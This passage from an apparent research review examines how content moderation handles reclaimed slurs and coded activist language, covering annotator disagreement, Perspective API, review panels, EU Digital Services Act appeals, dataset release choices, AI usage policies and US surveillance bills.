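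The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in AI. Fifty-four people filled in the first survey, and 21 completed the task. Each judged 100 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, depending on which community they belonged to. Six people judged the n-word posts. The paper gives inconsistent numbers for the other two groups, but its tables list six people for the f-word and nine for the b-word.

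Annotators saw only the text of each post and answered seven questions about it, including whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclaimed use is this, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
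| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| What is the main context? | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Is there a second context? (optional) | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is out-group? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

No figure is higher than 0.33, and researchers usually regard 0.80 as high. Some disagreements came from different cultural knowledge. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, and another thought it was nonsense. Other posts hardly fitted the questions, because the b-word referred to a dog or the f-word to a British cigarette.

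Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that people in the same community can relate to a slur differently. A transgender interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, regarding it as belonging mainly to gay men who are not transgender. This person would qualify for a panel of "LGBTQ+ reviewers" but still feel like an outsider to that word. People who discussed the b-word described differences between generations and countries. One who discussed the n-word distinguished the form ending in "-a", which Black speakers more often reclaim, from the form ending in "-er", which more strongly signals malice.

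Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective API. Their measure, average total variation (ATV), is the average gap between the share of annotators who would report a post and the score that Perspective gives it for attacking someone's identity:

ATV = (1/n) × Σ |Hᵢ − Pᵢ|

Here n is the number of posts, Hᵢ is the share of annotators who would report post i, and Pᵢ is Perspective's score for it. If one annotator in six would report a post that Perspective scores at 0.60, the gap is about 0.43. A lower ATV means Perspective's scores are closer to the annotators' judgements. The researchers calculated ATV separately for each assumption about the author.

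| Slur | Would report, in-group author | Would report, out-group author | ATV, in-group author | ATV, out-group author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for the n-word were close to annotators' judgements of its use by an outsider and far from their judgements of its use by a Black author. It scored all 100 posts at 0.40 or higher. Perspective is therefore likely to score Black users who reclaim the word as if they were outsiders.

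The size of the gap depends on the assumption that Perspective's score is a probability that people would call the post hateful. Six annotators also give only a rough estimate of a community's view. If half the community would report a post, the share in a random group of six would differ from one half by about 0.16 on average. The out-group figure of 0.14 is therefore about as small as this method could be expected to produce, but 0.42 is too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

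Perspective API is still running in early December 2026 but is due to close on 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, a Google unit, stopped accepting usage requests in February. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, discuss what the closure means for research that has relied on its scores. Nobody will be able to repeat the ATV comparison on new posts after the closure, but the evidence that annotators disagreed does not depend on Perspective.

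Chance and colleagues do not claim that their annotators represent their communities, and people in AI research networks are unusual in education and profession. The annotators also had no training. Because nobody from outside the communities labelled the same posts, the study cannot show whether insiders disagree more or less than other people would. The Italian annotators in the MultiPRIDE competition reached an agreement score of 0.60, so such low agreement is not inevitable.

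Even so, the low scores for the n-word in Chance and Chang's later audit are weak evidence about how well the models understand the word. When Chance and colleagues combined the two kinds of reclaimed use into one category, agreement among annotators about the n-word was −0.025, slightly lower than random labelling would produce. Another six annotators might reverse the majority's label, so a model could hardly match it.

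### Panels, split votes and doubtful cases

A panel of community members could make individual judgements less arbitrary. Suppose 70% of a community would leave a post up. A single member chosen at random would remove it 30% of the time, a three-person panel voting by majority about 22% of the time, and a nine-person panel about 10%. If the community were evenly divided, however, a panel of any size would be as likely to remove the post as to keep it.

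This calculation assumes that members vote independently. Showing them the software's flag first could make their votes less independent, as it apparently did with Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers. A platform would do better to hide the flag until everyone has voted.

Panels would also be hard to staff. Fewer than half of the people who answered Chance and colleagues' first survey finished the 100-post task, even with a $45 gift card, and a standing panel would have to read abuse of its own community indefinitely. One annotator was uncomfortable judging posts that mentioned groups they did not belong to, and 25 of the 300 posts contained more than one of the three slurs. The platform would also need to establish who belonged to each group, and might have to ask reviewers to disclose their race or sexuality.

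Chance and colleagues argue that disagreement among annotators is information about a community and that platforms should not treat it as error. A platform could record that two annotators out of six would report a post, instead of storing only "not hateful". It could then require five votes out of six to delete a post and fewer to stop recommending it. By contrast, Calabrese and colleagues argue that a written policy should determine the right answer, because a moderator has to make a single decision about each post.

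A policy can reconcile the two positions by specifying what to do about a split vote. However, a high threshold for removal would leave up some posts that a substantial minority of the targeted group finds hateful. Letting each user choose their own filters would avoid a common threshold, but Chance and colleagues cite a user study in which a participant objected to a switch for hiding the n-word because it would also hide Black people's reclaimed uses.

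Software can also send doubtful cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. *Careful Judge* (2026) tested a method for doing this with eight classifiers on HateBench, a hate-speech benchmark. On their own, the classifiers misclassified 14.5% to 44.7% of the items. With an error target of 5%, the method sent 16% to 30% of items to a person, while a simpler method sent 36% to 71%.

That would be a considerable saving, but abstaining helps only when the software has low confidence in its wrong classifications. A classifier that has learned to treat a dialect as offensive may misclassify posts in that dialect with high confidence. An overall target can also hide a high error rate for a small group. If 4% of posts were in a minority dialect and the system misclassified half of them, they would add only two percentage points to the total error rate.

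### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

An appeal lets the author of a post supply context that neither the software nor the first reviewer had. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes appealing a legal right. Article 17 normally requires a company that hosts users' posts to give the author clear and specific reasons if it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends the account because the content is illegal or breaks the company's rules. The company must state the facts and the rule it relied on, explain how to challenge the decision, and disclose any use of automated tools to find the post or decide what to do about it.

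Article 20 requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Under Article 21, a user can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision is not binding.

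The DSA therefore allows software to remove a post on its own, and guarantees human involvement only if the author complains. Even then, "supervision" need not mean that someone from the author's community, or anyone who understands the slang, reads the post. But for any complaint they cover, the rules would prohibit a fully automated rejection like the one Instagram gave the user who posted the al-Shifa Hospital video. A statement of reasons would also help people who stop posting about a whole subject because they do not know which word caused a penalty.

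The law also regulates some of the reports that lead to removals. Sekwenz and colleagues explain that Article 16 requires people who report illegal content to give reasons, a link and identifying information, and to declare that they are acting in good faith. Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This could help users who are mass-reported by hostile groups. It offers less protection when the reports allege only a breach of the platform's own rules, because Article 16 covers illegal content.

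Appeals correct mistakes. Meta reversed about a third of the decisions that the Palestinian organisation 7amleh challenged, and it restored the posts containing reclaimed slurs in the Oversight Board's cases. But a user has to notice the penalty and have time to contest it, and a post about a demonstration may be useless by the time it is restored.

### When the reviewer is the person the code was meant to exclude

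Panels, abstention and appeals can reduce misclassification, because a reviewer who recognises a mistake can leave the post up or restore it, but they cannot undo exposure. If EarShot proposed "rice bunny" as a dog whistle, a moderator would have to find out what the term meant before correctly rejecting it.

How much this matters depends on the reviewer. A member of the movement would learn nothing new. A moderator at a company with no interest in the subject might do little harm, as long as the company kept no record of the explanation. At Weibo, which had already censored the original hashtag, the review itself would expose the movement.

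Human review can even make a detector more useful to a censor, especially when reviewers are careful and well informed. Software alone could not identify which of the 8,700 terms in the Twitter estimate were worth pursuing, but a person could pick out the protest codes and discard the rest. Chinese content reviewers already do similar work when they report new coded references, which companies can use to train their models.

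A community panel would not entirely solve the problem, because its members might have to explain a phrase to convince the platform that it was harmless. Even a verdict without reasons, such as "harmless, used by activists", would reveal that the phrase was a code and who was using it. An author who appeals must also choose between losing the post and explaining it. The women who wrote "rice bunny" could have told Weibo that the phrase attacked nobody, but they were using it partly to hide their meaning from Weibo.

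## Limits on who may use the tools and the data

To reduce exposure, a safeguard has to limit who can obtain the detectors and the data behind them, or what people may do with them, before anyone deciphers a code. Researchers set some of these limits when they decide what to publish, and platforms, AI companies and legislatures can set others.

### What researchers publish and what they hold back

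Veloso and colleagues restrict access to part of SLAyiNG, their dataset of queer slang. Anyone can download the 3,405 sentences they judged harmless, the vocabulary, and information about the terms. They share the other 121 sentences, which they could not confidently call harmless, only with people who contact them directly, citing a "higher potential for misuse".

This restriction does little to prevent exposure. Someone searching for queer users would learn more from the public vocabulary than from 121 doubtful sentences. Many of the terms are also labelled with the community that uses them, such as drag performers or transgender people, so a searcher could choose seed terms for one group.

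The researchers probably protect people more by leaving material out of the dataset than by limiting who may use it. They started with a list of 792 Reddit forums and kept 264, after removing those that were inactive, private, open only by invitation or meant for adults. They also dropped the terms "femme dyke" and "transgender until graduation" because they could not find a rigorous definition of either. As a result, almost all the slang in the dataset had already been explained in public. The sentences are anonymous, but anyone could search Reddit for their exact wording and perhaps find the author.

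Sasse and colleagues published the code for FETCH! and recommended human oversight, but they did not recommend any limit on who may use the system. Withholding the code would have achieved little, because all of EarShot's components are freely available and a competent programmer could rebuild it from the paper, which includes the prompts.

Tedeschini and Fasulo published the code for AIWizards with a mock dataset, so that others can run and inspect the system without real people's tweets and biographies. They also added the note against using it to identify LGBTQ+ people. Without the real data, the part that recognises reclaimed slurs would be harder to copy, because it was trained on human labels. The part that guesses whether an author is LGBTQ+ would be easier to copy, because it was trained on a language model's answers, and anyone with a collection of tweets and biographies could generate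 more of them.

### Who can obtain the MultiPRIDE data

Tedeschini and Fasulo say they used mock data because the competition's organisers had not publicly released the official dataset. The organisers, Ferrando and colleagues, write that they made the training posts available to participants and released the test posts after the evaluation. Both accounts can be true if the organisers released the test posts only to people who asked for them. In their *Instruction for Participants*, Draetta, Ferrando and colleagues promised the training posts to the teams and the full dataset "upon request after the challenge".

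The data was fairly easy to obtain. According to MultiPRIDE's *How to Participate*, teams had to fill in a form, and the competition was open to everyone in industry and academia. About 50 researchers took part. At least three teams used commercial services from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to translate or classify posts, so the text also reached those companies. The restriction may not last, because Cutugno, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) announce plans in *EVALITA 2026* to put the whole campaign's data on GitHub, as far as the terms of the original sources allow.

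The documents also differ on the licence. The organisers' paper gives a Creative Commons licence that permits any use with attribution. The instructions for participants link to a stricter one, which forbids commercial use and requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms. *Multi-PRIDE Task at Evalita 2026* (Madeddu, 2025) also lists the competition's GitHub repository under the stricter licence. The difference matters to companies, but neither licence forbids surveillance, and a police force could plausibly argue that its use was non-commercial.

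These data are more sensitive than a list of slang because they consist of real people's posts and biographies. The organisers replaced usernames with "@user" in their published examples, but a search for the exact wording of a post or biography could still lead to the account. If the post was labelled "reclaimed", finding the account would identify someone who is probably LGBTQ+.

### What licences and misuse statements can enforce

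Veloso and colleagues write that they do not condone using their SLAyiNG dataset to reinforce stereotypes or promote bigotry. Their statement does not mention surveillance. It also has no legal force, because they released the dataset "where legally permissible" under a licence that allows any use with attribution. Someone could use its vocabulary to find transgender people on Reddit, against the researchers' wishes, without breaking the licence.

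Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid particular uses of a model, program or dataset. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) explains that the OpenRAIL versions otherwise let people use, change and share the work freely, provided they pass the restrictions on. A researcher could publish a dog-whistle detector under such a licence, with a clause against government surveillance.

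Whoever issued the licence would then have to discover a violation and act on it. If a security service ran a detector on its own computers, the developer would have little evidence of how it was used. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) argues that developers lack the means to check whether users comply. It also describes how the clauses have diverged as licence writers added, removed and reworded them, so a use that one licence forbids may be allowed under another.

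Users can also avoid the restrictions by choosing another model. Meta's Llama models come with a use policy, whereas prominent models from Mistral have open-source licences that don't restrict how people use them. Sasse and colleagues tested both kinds in EarShot's DIRECT version. On Reddit, the best Llama model had an F0.5 score of 23.29 and the Mistral model 21.18. On Gab, the scores were 3.52 and 3.42. Someone who wanted to decode protest language without breaking a licence would therefore have lost little performance by choosing Mistral.

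### Dual-use checklists

In 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology about the misuse of their research. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their work, but only 46% thought about it often or always. 31.8% said they did nothing to prevent misuse. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the share of all researchers who do nothing may be higher.

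The researchers used the answers to write a checklist of eight questions for the ethics forms that conferences already use. The first question is whether researchers have stated the intended use of what they made. The next four are whether others could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three are whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution gave them ethics training that covered misuse, and whether an ethics board reviewed and approved the work.

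For EarShot, the answer to the questions about surveillance and oppression would be yes, but the checklist does not specify what should happen then. Sasse and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk to activists and published the code anyway. The questions about prevention might have made them explain why they set no limits on access. A conference could also reject a paper that lacked a satisfactory explanation, but it could not control copies of the software already in circulation.

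Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist as a starting point, and cite the criticism that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who create software. They also point out that ethics boards usually consider harm to a study's participants and seldom its wider effects on society. A search for coded language in public posts may therefore get little scrutiny. They discuss an idea from Bernstein and colleagues for a separate board that would review a project's effects on society when researchers submit their proposal. In a trial, the board's comments influenced the proposals. A review at that stage could change what a team collects or builds, whereas a checklist completed just before publication mostly affects how the team describes its work.

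### The arguments for and against publication

Open data lets outsiders find mistakes its creators missed. Sap and colleagues found the bias against African American English by examining datasets made by other researchers. Members of a community can also correct a published definition, and Veloso and colleagues have left SLAyiNG open to revision. They cite earlier research in which English word lists for content moderation did not separate insulting queer terms from harmless ones. A moderator with a better glossary might leave more harmless posts up.

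Publishing the data can also improve the models. When Veloso and colleagues further trained a small language model on SLAyiNG's harmless sentences, its measured bias fell for every queer group they tested. They also value archives for their own sake, because online material is disappearing and queer resources face political attacks.

The main argument for restricting access is that a hostile searcher could use a glossary of in-group terms as a ready-made list of seed terms. For example, they could give EarShot the terms in SLAyiNG, and the example sentences would help EarShot find similar posts.

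One reply is that general language models have already learned many of these terms. This is convincing for established slang, because Wiktionary and the other glossaries behind SLAyiNG were public before the dataset existed, and current models have probably been trained on much of their content. The reply is weaker for recent codes. GPT-3 could produce few of the dog whistles that began online. Newer models should do better, but a code that only a few dozen people use may not appear in any training data.

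The reply may also be weaker for some minorities. Veloso and colleagues found that small language models predicted drag, non-binary, Black and Latin American queer slang less accurately than other queer slang. If larger models have the same gaps, these communities could have the most to gain and to lose from publication. A classifier that knew their slang might flag fewer harmless posts, but they could lose some of the protection that outsiders' ignorance gives them.

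The best test for whether to publish a coded term is probably whether outsiders can already look up its meaning. Withholding a glossary of well-known slang would inconvenience auditors and moderators without stopping a determined searcher. But researchers should not publish a code that only its users understand unless those users agree. This rule would allow a paper about "rice bunny" now that newspapers have explained it, but not a paper that revealed its latest replacement. The rule would be hard to apply to automatic discovery, because a system like EarShot can return unfamiliar terms before anyone has asked the people who use them. Researchers could still publish the system's error rates and keep those terms private until they have checked whether the rule allows publication.

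### Platforms' rules for their data

Social media companies can refuse to supply data for surveillance. In 2016 Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off Geofeedia, a company that had marketed their users' posts to police as a way to monitor protests. The next year Facebook barred developers from using its data to build surveillance tools. Platforms enforce such rules themselves, mainly by ending a developer's access.

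Limits on access restrict only people who need that access. Sasse and colleagues, for example, collected posts from Gab with an automatic downloader, and a police analyst can read public posts without special access. A rule for outside developers also does not restrict a platform's own staff, who carry out much of the censorship in China.

### AI companies' usage policies

A company that runs a language model on its own servers has more control than a researcher who publishes one, because customers have to send it their requests. For example, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes a rule in Anthropic's policy for its Claude models against tracking people's communication, location or emotional state without their consent. The policy also forbids customers to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization".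 In its *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic rewrote the section on law enforcement but said this did not change what it allows.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies these principles to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Customers may not use agents to monitor people's online activity without notice or consent, or to build profiles based on protected attributes. A government censor who used Claude to look for replacements for "rice bunny" would break the policy. A platform that had an agent compile profiles of users it judged to be gay would probably break it too, even if the platform meant to protect them from misclassification. The quoted rules would not prevent a platform from using Claude for ordinary hate-speech moderation.

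Anthropic's Safeguards Team enforces the policy. The company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total does not separate surveillance from other violations, so it does not show how often the company catches people who monitor others.

The rules are hard to enforce because they depend on a customer's purpose, which may not be clear from a request. A moderator and a censor could send the same EarShot prompt. The accounts that OpenAI banned for planning to monitor social media were easier to recognise because the users had described their projects to ChatGPT. A more careful user could submit the posts without explanation. A large volume of posts about one protest might still look suspicious, but a platform's moderators could also have a legitimate reason to send them.

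Governments may also get different terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic adjust its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic alone decides whether they are adequate. People whose posts an agency analysed under such a contract might never learn what the contract permitted.

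American agencies have pressed for looser rules. Gizmodo reports that the policy had frustrated federal agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute appeared to win Anthropic public support. Tech Policy Press' *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Google's and Apple's stores.

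The episode is evidence that a company can keep such a rule under heavy pressure, at least for a time. But an agency that one company refuses can try another, or run an open model on its own computers, so that no outside company receives its requests. EarShot's models were all open models.

### Proposals before the US Congress

In June 2026 two bills addressed government interference with online speech. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed one in response to complaints about both the Biden and Trump administrations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026). The office of Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican, announced the other, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, in *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*. In October Americans for Responsible Innovation called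 for another law, aimed directly at monitoring.

| Proposal | What it would forbid or penalise | Who would enforce it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Wyden's bill | Officials coercing broadcasters, online services or AI providers to act against lawful speech, or trying to | Courts, through lawsuits against officials | Monitoring by an agency itself, and voluntary cooperation by companies |
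| Preventing AI Censorship Act | Federal employees using AI to violate First Amendment rights | Courts, through lawsuits by citizens | State and local police, and monitoring that nobody discovers |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal | Federally funded police using or buying AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' posts | Probably the agencies that provide the funds | Monitoring of selected people, and tools that decode meanings without scoring sentiment |

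Cruz and Wyden's bill would apply if an official threatened TikTok to make it remove the "cute winter boots" posts. It would also create a system for disclosing what officials say to companies about users' speech, as McKinney (2026) explains in *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. This could reveal pressure that users would otherwise never hear about. But the bill would not stop an agency from collecting and decoding the same posts itself. It might not cover pressure on an AI company to permit surveillance either, because that is not obviously a demand to act against anyone's speech.

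Hageman's bill depends on people knowing that a federal employee has violated their rights. Someone whose post was removed because of an official's AI system might find out and sue, but someone whose private slang an analyst had decoded probably wouldn't find out. It is also uncertain whether a court would treat reading and interpreting public posts as a violation in itself. The lawsuit over ICE's monitoring may help settle that.

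The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to addressing exposure, because it would restrict monitoring even if no posts were removed. The group argues that scoring the sentiment of everyone's posts draws police attention to opinions instead of actions. But a program that searched for substitutes for "ice" could work without scoring sentiment. To cover it, Congress would have to define the forbidden practice more broadly, for example as automated analysis of the political meaning of people's speech without suspicion of a crime. That definition could also prevent police from searching for coded threats, so it would need an exception for such searches, which police might interpret loosely.

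Congress is also considering limits on the collection of private data. Brown (2026), in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*, supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill, as a way to end warrantless searches and government purchases of sensitive personal data. The debate is tied to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. As of late October 2026, Congress had not voted on the renewal and was expected to do so after the November elections. A warrant requirement could protect activists who explain their codes to one another in private messages, but it would do much less for those who use coded hashtags in public, because agencies can read public posts without searching private messages or buying data.
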